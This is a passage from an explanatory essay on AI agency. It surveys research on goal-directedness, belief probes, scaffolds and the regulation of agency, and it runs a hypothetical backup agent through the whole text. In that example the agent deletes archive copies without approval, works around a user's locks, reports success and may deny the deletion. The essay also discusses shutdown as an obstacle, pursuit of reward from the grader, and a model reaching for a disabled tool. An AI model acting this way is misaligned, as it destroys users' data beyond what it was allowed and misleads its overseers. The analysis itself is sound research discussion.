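It could also work against its users more persistently. Suppose the employee sets the number of copies back to 30, and a timer sends the original request again every night. When the disk fills up, the system may change the setting to 14 again. If the employee locks the configuration file, the system may delete the old copies directly. This requires only a model that can find another way to a goal when the first way is blocked. The system doesn't need to own its actions or care about continuing to exist. The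 bacterium meets all of Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions but could not affect the archive.

Norms of its own could still make a system more dangerous, because a system organised around its own survival would have a lasting reason to resist being switched off. But a goal that people give a system can supply a similar reason for as long as the task lasts, since the system can't finish the task if it is off. Wong argues more generally in *Interrogating artificial agency* that even if artificial agency depends on human agency, the artificial system can still act.

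Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn against treating language models as harmless statistical machines. They note that a person can discard a wrong answer in a chat, but errors can build up when a system runs alone. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, a run of 50 steps has only about a 36% chance of being entirely right. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that because current systems are not agents, people should keep fail-safes in place and check the output.

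### Who can be blamed

The view is much clearer about blame. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and Leighton traces it to the people who develop, deploy and use a model. Even List, who is much more willing to credit AI systems with free will, says that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats normative standing as something people confer within their own practices, so a system could not gain it through capability alone.

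In the backup run, the blame could therefore fall on the employee who made the request, whoever switched off the approvals, and the companies that built the wrapper and trained the model. Keshet's argument doesn't settle how to divide the blame among them, and legal liability follows separate rules. These people and companies would be no less to blame if the system's closing message had included an apology for the sixteen copies.

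## The view that whatever is best predicted by its goals is an agent

After losing sixteen copies, the employee needs to know what the system will do the next time the disk fills up. Nobody could work that out by tracing signals through the server's chips. The wrapper's code is easier to read, but it shows only that tool calls will run, not which ones the model will make. It is much quicker to assume that the system wants the backup to run and knows the disk is full, and then work out what anyone with that aim and knowledge would do. Dennett called these three methods the physical, design and intentional stances. He held that any system people can predict well with the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

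### How good the predictions have to be

Philosophers call this approach interpretationism. In *What does ChatGPT want?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) define it as the view that a system holds a given set of beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it holds them, and that it is rational, predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

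The definition sets no standard for how good the predictions must be. People can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 °C, but a description of its switch works just as well, so attributing a want to it adds nothing. The equivalent description of the backup system would list the tool calls the model makes in response to every possible log, and nobody has such a list.

The definition also places no conditions on what happens inside the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if no part of the program represents them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a system that looks up every reply in an enormous table.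 If the table held a language model's replies, we could predict it from the intentional stance exactly as well as we predict the model. Many people conclude that belief requires more than predictability. This objection matters less for safety, because a table that issued the same tool calls as the model would delete the same files.

### Applying the view to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in two. They first ask whether language models represent the world internally, and conclude that the models do. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves from Othello games without describing the rules or the board. Probes could still read the contents of the squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

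Goldstein and Levinstein then ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires. In one conversation, a chatbot might recommend keeping all 30 copies, and in the next it might recommend deleting half of them. If nothing relevant had changed, no single set of goals would predict both answers. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests planning towards goals, but call the evidence inconclusive. They also consider it possible that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether the models have beliefs.

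Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question about the capital of France. They then assume that mental capacities come in connected networks, so that a system able to answer questions and make suggestions also has beliefs and desires. A sceptic will object that "understands" already assumes the conclusion, and the book devotes two chapters to defending this starting point. Many interpretationists would welcome the conclusion, but Cappelen and Dever don't base it on how well people can predict the model.

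Cappelen and Dever treat mistakes differently from interpretationists. They argue that poor performance is no evidence against a mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they think. Aliens with perfect memories would be just as wrong to deny that humans have minds because humans can't recall what happened 742 days ago. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss language models over a few strange errors. For an interpretationist, however, erratic behaviour counts against a model because it makes predictions from beliefs and goals less accurate.

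### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses an even simpler notion. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023), an AI system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever happens inside the system. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals. A chess program has a narrow want of this kind, since it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

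Soares argues that this kind of wanting comes with the ability to do long tasks. A large engineering project will run into problems nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target after every surprise would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep finding ways around obstacles and returning to the same target. When Soares wrote this, language models did badly at such projects, and some people took their apparent lack of desires as a reason to worry less about AI. Soares replied that the poor performance and the apparent lack of desires were two descriptions of the same fact and would change together.

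Soares adds, with less argument, that a system's target may differ from the one its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system that has become very good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Critics object that a system can be good at answering "how would one get X?" without wanting X. It would answer just as well if asked about Y, which shows that it can work out how to reach either outcome but doesn't show that it prefers one. If someone connected such a model to tools and asked it again after every step, the resulting system would pursue X past obstacles and so meet Soares's definition. But whoever writes the prompt could change the target at any time. Arguments that AI systems might turn against people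 depend on the systems having goals that people can't see, test or change, and the critics say that meeting Soares's definition doesn't establish that a system's goals have any of these properties.

One reply is that nobody can write out a full plan for a long project in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible surprise, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. The critics accept this, but answer that the model can keep answering questions throughout the project. Developers could also train it by having a person rate each hour of work rather than the result after six months. The model might then aim for a good rating each hour without caring about the final result. It is unclear whether systems trained this way could compete with systems trained on final results. A later review posted under the essay suggests that a system could want to act with integrity as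 well as to achieve its goal, and that integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

The office could test this by adding an instruction to keep all 30 copies even if the backup fails. If the system then reports the full disk and stops, the prompt controls its target, at least in this respect. If it still deletes copies to get a successful run, the critics' reassurance doesn't apply.

### Measuring goal-directedness

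A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

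Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and E[R_π] is its expected score on the task. The policy π₀ acts at random. The maximum is taken over every policy π* with the same relevant capabilities as the system, so it is the expected score the system would get if it fully used those capabilities. A value of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the system does no better than chance.

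Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 17 cm with its measuring skill. If it averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measured badly but made full use of the skill it had could still score 1.

To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues broke four tasks into parts and tested the parts separately. They then ran 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. All four tasks took place in a text-based world of three to five blocks.

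| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
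| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All of the above |

The instrument's readings had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. That is 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block, which averaging nine readings would reduce to 0.3 cm. The models had learned that repeated measurements help, but all eight, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

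Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest but still appeared to fall somewhat short on the information gathering and combined tasks. Skill and goal-directedness did not always go together. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly when that was the whole task, yet did no better than other models when building was the last part of a larger task. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the two leaders came close to what their abilities allowed. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level of its estimated capability.

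These models are now old, and the test covers one simple world. Everitt and colleagues also tested the models without elaborate wrappers and excluded reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. More fundamentally, the formula only scores pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its replies short, for example, might stop taking measurements because it is pursuing brevity. A low score can therefore mean either that a system pursues no goal very hard or that it pursues a different one.

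### Comparing what a model does with what it represents

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model made a wrong move because it pursued its goal weakly or because it had a false belief. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore tried to identify the model's beliefs separately from its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Someone who only wants better predictions can use any evidence that helps, even if Cappelen and Dever are right that research on a model's internal mechanisms can't reveal its mental states.

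The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a square grid and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. On average, 97.3% of its steps were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model also handled an intermediate goal, fetching the key and getting through every time a locked door blocked the way.

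When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, since keys usually matter in games. Someone who predicted its steps only from the goal in the prompt would not have expected it to go towards the key.

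Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It roughly located the model and the goal but missed or misplaced many walls. The researchers treated this reconstruction as the model's belief about the grid. Averaged across grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

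This conclusion calls for caution because two of the four directions on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some wrong steps would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% on average. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they had reduced a blurred representation to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructions fitted the steps better than the real grid did, but this also made the test easier to pass.

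Another set of probes tested for plans by predicting the model's next ten steps from its activations. They predicted all ten at once so that they couldn't work out later steps from earlier ones. Before the model began its written reasoning, the best of these probes got the first step right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five steps right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, because paths often continue in a straight line. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first step rose to 66.5%, but accuracy on longer sequences fell.

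A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of step only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the step. Replacing activations in single layers at the positions where their probes worked had no such effect. The study therefore supports describing the model as acting on a rough map, but it doesn't show that the map the probes found caused the steps.

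### Whether one belief predicts many answers

A person who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella, moves the picnic and turns down a bet on sunshine. Smolin and Wilder looked for this pattern in language models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For every case, they asked each model 16 questions in separate prompts, three about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision that depended on it.

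They then represented the model's degree of belief in each case by a single number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

log(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model answers yes, αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted for that decision, and βⱼ is positive. A stronger belief must therefore always make a yes more likely. This restriction matters because a formula without it could fit almost any behaviour. If the model has nothing like a stable belief about a case, a value of z inferred from some of its answers should predict the others badly.

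The formula's predictions were accurate for the most capable of the nine models. Smolin and Wilder measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the best models, they stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third. Asking such a model for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive value of combining its other answers.

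Some of the decisions came in matched versions that should have the same answer. In one version, failing to test a patient with the disease is r times as bad as testing a patient without it. If p is the probability of disease, the expected loss is r · p from skipping the test and 1 − p from doing it. Testing is better when r · p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (r + 1). With r = 2, the model should test whenever p is above one third. A second version gave this threshold directly, and a third presented the choice as a bet at equivalent odds. In all three versions, GPT-5.6 Terra's answers changed close to the threshold. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet.

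Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single run. They had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs with the same weights and the same evidence can therefore form different beliefs, so the office couldn't rely on Monday's run to predict Tuesday's.

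This is good evidence that talk of beliefs helps to predict what capable models do in decisions of this kind, but it is weaker evidence of agency. A medical risk calculator that computes one number and compares it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly, though it couldn't play Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder looked only at single decisions, and many of their prompts supplied the aims. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

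### Inferring beliefs and goals from the same behaviour

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that someone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can make a good guess at the third. People usually know what an animal desires. A dog that believes nobody is watching will probably take unattended food, and a dog that leaves the food probably believes someone is watching. With a language model, people often know neither the beliefs nor the desires and must infer both from its behaviour.

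The kidney decisions show how serious this problem is. Testing is worthwhile when r · p / (1 − p) is greater than 1, so the decision depends only on the product of r and the odds of disease, p / (1 − p). Suppose one system assigns disease a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and weights a missed case six times as heavily as a needless test. Another assigns a probability of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and weights a missed case one and a half times as heavily. The product is 1.5 for both. If the second system's odds are always four times the first's, the two will make the same decision about every patient. Stating r in the prompt avoids this problem only if the model adopts the stated value as its own.

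An example from Smith and colleagues shows the same problem in conversation. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model may have been trying to deceive the user but unable to stop itself from explaining, or it may have been combining two trained habits, refusing dangerous requests and keeping to the format a user asks for. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because a model intent on deceiving the user would probably not announce it.

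Changing the prompt to test an explanation can also change the model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its answers weren't lies. A model can also treat a described situation as a cue to play a character, and the character's beliefs and aims may then predict its replies better than any the model itself has.

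Conversation makes it harder to infer what a model believes, because the model's statements are almost the only things it does. If someone says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, the refusal is better evidence of what they believe. When a chatbot contradicts an earlier claim, people have no independent action to help them choose between the two statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that studying coding agents and similar systems might help, because such systems can act against what they say.

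Tools help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the employee asks the backup system whether it deleted anything, and it answers no. The log of tool calls shows a deletion, so the answer is false. But if the wrapper had replaced the earlier text with a summary that left out the deletion, the model may have had no information about it. To tell this apart from an attempt to hide the deletion, someone would have to restore the missing text and ask again.

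Another approach would be to set the model's belief first and then see what it does. Some of Soares's critics think that a model rewarded across many different settings is particularly likely to pursue reward itself, or something that usually comes with it. Such a model is hard to tell from one that aims to serve its users, because graders mostly reward what users want. Researchers could try to train a model to believe that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, so that the two aims would lead to different behaviour.

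The outcome of such a test would depend on whether the model really held both beliefs. Smith and colleagues warn that training a model to hold a belief sometimes fails, particularly when the belief is implausible, and that researchers have to check whether the model holds it, as they would with any other belief. A model that absorbed the belief about its grader more thoroughly than the one about its users might side with the grader for that reason alone.

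If training does give a system the goal of satisfying its grader, people who use the intentional stance need to attribute that goal to it instead. The employee would then predict the backup system's behavior better by asking what would make the run look successful than by asking what would keep the archive safe. In the original run, the two questions had different answers at step 4, when deleting sixteen copies produced a log that read "backup completed".

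## The view that the agent is the model together with its wrapper

Neither the model nor the wrapper alone could have deleted the sixteen copies, so some people count the two together as the agent. Many programmers use the word this way. Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop towards a goal. He considered adding that a user must set the goal, but left this out because one model now sometimes sets goals for another.

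### What each side of the boundary does

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the division in detail, calling the trained model the learned core and the software around it the runtime. The title refers to Descartes, who separated mind from body, but the paper is about control and makes no claim about minds. By control it means the mechanisms that turn predictions into actions and correct those actions when something goes wrong. Brains connect these mechanisms densely to the parts that predict, whereas in a system like the backup agent, programmers wrote many of them as ordinary code.

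| Function | Side | In the backup system |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what to try next | Learned core | Connects the full disk with the number of copies |
| Choosing a tool and its arguments | Learned core | Proposes 14 in place of 30 |
| Permissions | Runtime | Lets the change through without approval |
| Memory | Runtime | Adds each result to the input, and keeps nothing for the next night |
| Retries | Runtime | Could repeat a query that timed out |
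| Stopping rules | Runtime | Ends the run after a reply without a tool call, or at a step limit |

Because only text in a fixed format passes between the model and the wrapper, the system is easy to log and restrict. Relying on this text also makes the system's behaviour sensitive to details such as the wording of a tool's description or the layout of stored notes. A poor wrapper can hide what a model can do, so a minor repair to the wrapper may make the system far more capable than it was when tested.

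Wrappers vary widely in how much they control. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents and compared them on 12 dimensions. Agentless takes every bug through the same stages, so the code determines the order of work. Seven agents mainly use a simple loop in which the model picks each next action. Moatless Tools offers 37 types of action and can run a tree search, in which the wrapper explores several candidate repairs and selects which to develop based on scores. During this search, much of the run-time decision-making happens in the wrapper. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 agents combine several such patterns.

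Some functions depend on both the model and the wrapper. The runtime ends the loop when a reply contains no tool call, but the model's output determines when that happens. *Agents* (2026), a short guide for programmers, compares two coding agents with the same loop. The first edits a file and says it has finished. The second edits the file, runs the tests, fixes what failed and runs them again before it replies, although nothing in the code requires this. The guide attributes such behavior mostly to instructions in the prompt, and increasingly to training.

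### Why training is a separate matter

The Cartesian cut is a boundary in the running system. The model behind it may have learned only to predict text, or reinforcement learning may have trained it on thousands of tool runs. Both systems have the same architecture as long as outside code holds the permissions, memory and stopping rules. Knowing the architecture is therefore not enough to determine what aims or habits training has given the model.

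Training can still move functions from the wrapper into the model. Suppose the backup wrapper has a rule that makes the model read the log after every change. A model that was rewarded in training for successful repairs may learn to read the log anyway, which would make the rule redundant. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that this shift will continue as models learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. Companies may also sell a model and its wrapper as a single product, in which case the boundary between them remains but customers can't see it.

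Such systems should depend less on the details of the wrapper and cope better with long tasks. According to the paper, they would also be harder to oversee, because people can read and edit a stopping rule in code but not a learned habit. Permissions would still limit what the system can reach, but the model would increasingly determine how the system responds to those limits, including whether it looks for gaps in them.

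### Language agents and their readable goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that a wrapper can make an AI system much safer. They discuss "language agents", whose wrappers keep files of ordinary sentences that serve as beliefs, desires and plans. Their main example is the simulated town with the Valentine's party, where each character's goals are in a written backstory and the model writes a plan for each day. The argument doesn't require these characters to have real beliefs or desires, only to behave as if they do.

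Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design reduces three familiar problems:

- **Badly specified rewards.** Researchers once rewarded a system for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the brick over instead. A language agent can receive the instruction "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough common sense to know what that means.
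- **Goals that generalise wrongly.** A system that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys when there were few chests to open. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only the keys it needs, because the model understands what keys are for.
- **Behaviour that nobody can interpret.** People can read a language agent's goals and plans in its files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the benefit with an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of permanent human disempowerment, given human-level AI, at about 10%. His figure is the product of four probabilities, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95. They divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.05%. Much milder reductions give 1.9%. The result depends heavily on the size of the reductions, for which they offer arguments but no measurements.

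The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues later provided some evidence against the prediction about keys, because the model sometimes fetched a useless key even though the prompt stated its goal in plain English. A written goal usefully shows what somebody asked the system to do, but the model's weights also affect what the system pursues.

Easier control also helps people who want to do harm. The philosopher Yum raises this objection, and Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

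### Measuring and limiting agency

If agency belongs to the whole system, regulators might be able to limit it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose treating agency as a quantity separate from intelligence, with three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person. Goal persistence is how well it keeps to a goal when obstacles block its first approach. The backup system would score high on independent operation, because it changed the setting while its question to the administrator was still a draft.

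Boddy and Joseph want to train probes that measure each dimension from the model's activations, and then control that dimension by steering. A controller would adjust the steering strength until the probe's reading matched a target between −1 and 1. An operator could set each of these "agency sliders" separately. For critical infrastructure, for example, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity, low independence and high persistence.

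With such measurements, regulators could require tests before release and set limits for particular industries. Insurers could charge more for systems with high readings, and governments could ban any system that measures above a fixed level. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet built the sliders, and they say the approach needs testing across different systems.

Their method also fits their definition poorly, because they call agency a property of the system but their probes measure only the model. A nightly timer can add persistence, and switching off approvals can add independence, without necessarily changing the model's activations in any single run. An operator could turn the persistence slider down and a retry rule could restore the persistence. A regulator would also need to examine the permissions, timers and retry rules, or measure how the complete system behaves.

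### Dividing a change between the model and the wrapper

Measuring complete systems makes it tempting to ask how much of the behaviour comes from each part. Suppose an office tries two models with two wrappers on many small repairs and counts how often a run changes a setting that nobody asked it to change. Wrapper 1 opens only the files of the failing program, while wrapper 2 opens the whole server. These results are invented:

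| | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 60% |

Going from model A with wrapper 1 to model B with wrapper 2 raises the rate by 58 percentage points. If the office changes the model first, the rate rises by 18 points to 20%, and the new wrapper then adds 40. If it changes the wrapper first, the rate rises by 8 points to 10%, and the new model then adds 50. Averaging over the two orders gives

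model: (18 + 50) / 2 = 34 points

wrapper: (40 + 8) / 2 = 24 points

Averages of this kind are called Shapley values, after a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. They always add up to the total and give every order equal weight. Model B raises the rate by 18 points with the old wrapper, and wrapper 2 raises it by 8 points with the old model. The remaining 32 points (60 − 20 − 10 + 2) are the interaction, which appears only when the office uses both. The averages assign half of the interaction to each part. This is a reasonable convention, but another analyst could correctly report 18, 8 and 32 separately.

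The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Wrapper 2 multiplies the odds of an unrequested change by 5.4 with model A and by 6 with model B, so its effect on the odds is almost the same for both models.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, uses another common method, which divides the variation in scores among the model, the wrapper and their interaction. In the invented table, the overall average is 23%. The models' averages lie 17 points either side of it, the wrappers' averages lie 12 points either side, and the interaction accounts for 8 points in each cell. Squaring these numbers gives 289, 144 and 64, so the model's share of the total is 58%, the wrapper's is 29% and the interaction's is 13%. *MedicalHarness* includes the interaction in its "harness share", which would bring the wrapper to 42%.

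Such shares apply only to the models and wrappers being compared. If the office had compared model B with a near copy of itself, the wrapper would have accounted for almost all of the difference, even though no model or wrapper had become more or less dangerous. The separate cells are more useful for deciding what to replace. Going back to wrapper 1 reduces the 60% figure by 40 percentage points, and going back to model A reduces it by 50. The two reductions add up to more than 58 points because either change removes the interaction.

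### What comparisons of real systems have found

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five wrapper components: tools, memory, an instruction to plan, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.204 out of 1 in combinations with tools and 0.043 in those without. Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, a weighted average of how much adding it changed the score. Tools accounted for 70% of the total, ignoring whether each value was positive or negative. The planning instruction had a negative value, so adding it lowered the score on average.

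Over ten repetitions, the model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school mathematics problems, the best combination had three components and solved 43%, compared with 24% for all five. Each run had at most four short steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about long jobs. But it shows that adding components to a wrapper can make the system perform worse, and that which components help depends on the task.

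In comparisons of many models and wrappers (also called scaffolds) on coding tasks, the model usually explains more of the difference in results than the wrapper does. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. These figures come from a set in which every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran at least two models. In the full data, the scaffold's share rises to 38%, but most of those runs use a model and a scaffold that appear in no other run, so the split depends heavily on statistical assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that particular pairings explain little of the overall variation.

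Individual results can differ widely even when the average difference is small. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's agent. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, but 38% or 39% with two others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on a coding test with its developer's scaffold than with a public one. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the same with three models in four scaffolds, but it ran only 15 tasks per combination, and its largest swing amounted to four tasks.

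All of these studies measured success at assigned tasks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, came closer to measuring safety by giving six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds. Over 60,112 scored answers, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation. Two scaffolds had almost no effect on average. The third, which split each question among several model calls and combined their answers, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points.

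Individual models differed far more than this. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With the scaffold that split questions, Claude Opus 4.6's share of safe answers was 16.8 points lower than when it answered directly, while Llama 4's was 18.8 points higher. Part of the reason was that the scaffold usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed the question on, so the models answering it faced a different kind of question. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each combination of model and scaffold. However, the experiment scored answers to questions, and the office's invented table would need real runs with real tools.

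### Whether stronger models need less wrapper

Many people expect wrappers to matter less as models improve. Liu's results partly support this. The best combination beat the full set of five components by 32% with the 8B model, by 19% with a 70B model from the same family, and by less than 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. For Haiku, the four components other than tools added only 0.2 points. But components didn't always become less useful as models improved, since the reflection prompt hurt the 8B model and helped the 70B one. Better models may still benefit from a good wrapper, even if a poor one harms them less.

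Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested more recent models. He built one general wrapper around OpenAI's Codex and used it unchanged for visual puzzle games, text mazes and practical command-line work. Two versions differed only in whether they instructed the model to continue until it had finished or to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A short script answered these reports by reminding the model of the goal and telling it to continue, without giving any advice.

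This second version scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and did better in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes. On command-line work the differences were small, and neither version was consistently better. The extra pauses may have helped by leading the model to reread the task description, or by giving it more computation, since costs rose by 2% to 52% on the puzzles.

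Rodionov then compared the second version with a wrapper designed for the puzzles. The specialised wrapper organised the records by level and attempt, made the model keep a written account of the game, and used a script to restart lost games. It supplied no extra rules or solutions. An intermediate version added only the scripted restarts to the general wrapper.

| Model and effort setting | General wrapper | With scripted restarts | Specialised wrapper | Share of the missing points recovered by specialising |
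|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 76% |

The advantage of specialising shrinks from about 18 points to about 7 as the models get stronger. But with the strongest setting, the general wrapper falls only 9 points short of a perfect score, and specialising recovers about three quarters of that shortfall (last column). The gap in points has to shrink as scores approach 100, so it can't show on its own that wrappers are becoming unimportant. The specialised wrapper also cost more in every case, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

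The task description already included the rule that the model should restart after losing a game and avoid restarting otherwise. Scripting this rule in code still recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap. A model can have the relevant information and fail to use it reliably, whereas code applies a rule every time.

Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, expects that the language models people use in the near future will be what programmers now call scaffolds. *The Cartesian Cut* expects learned control to replace much of the wrapper. Both forecasts could come true if companies train models together with particular wrappers and sell the result under one name. Stronger models may need fewer written procedures for each task, but any system with tools still needs code to run them and set what they are allowed to access.

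Wrapper code can have gaps. Rodionov had switched off web search in Codex, but another part of the product still provided a search tool. The model tried to call it in 15 of 8,424 task runs. Rodionov excluded every batch of results that contained such an attempt and disabled that part of the product.

### Whether use or training makes a model an agent

If a wrapper can turn a model into part of an agent, as the combined view holds, then a harmless model could become dangerous without any further training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. They warn that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action.

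Online commenters on the proposal disagreed about where the agency would then come from. One wrote that a system becomes an agent as soon as anybody plans to act on its advice. Another replied that training determines whether a system is an agent, because agency depends on what the system is trying to do, not on what people do with its output. A third suggested that the model alone might not be an agent, but that the model together with the way people use it might be.

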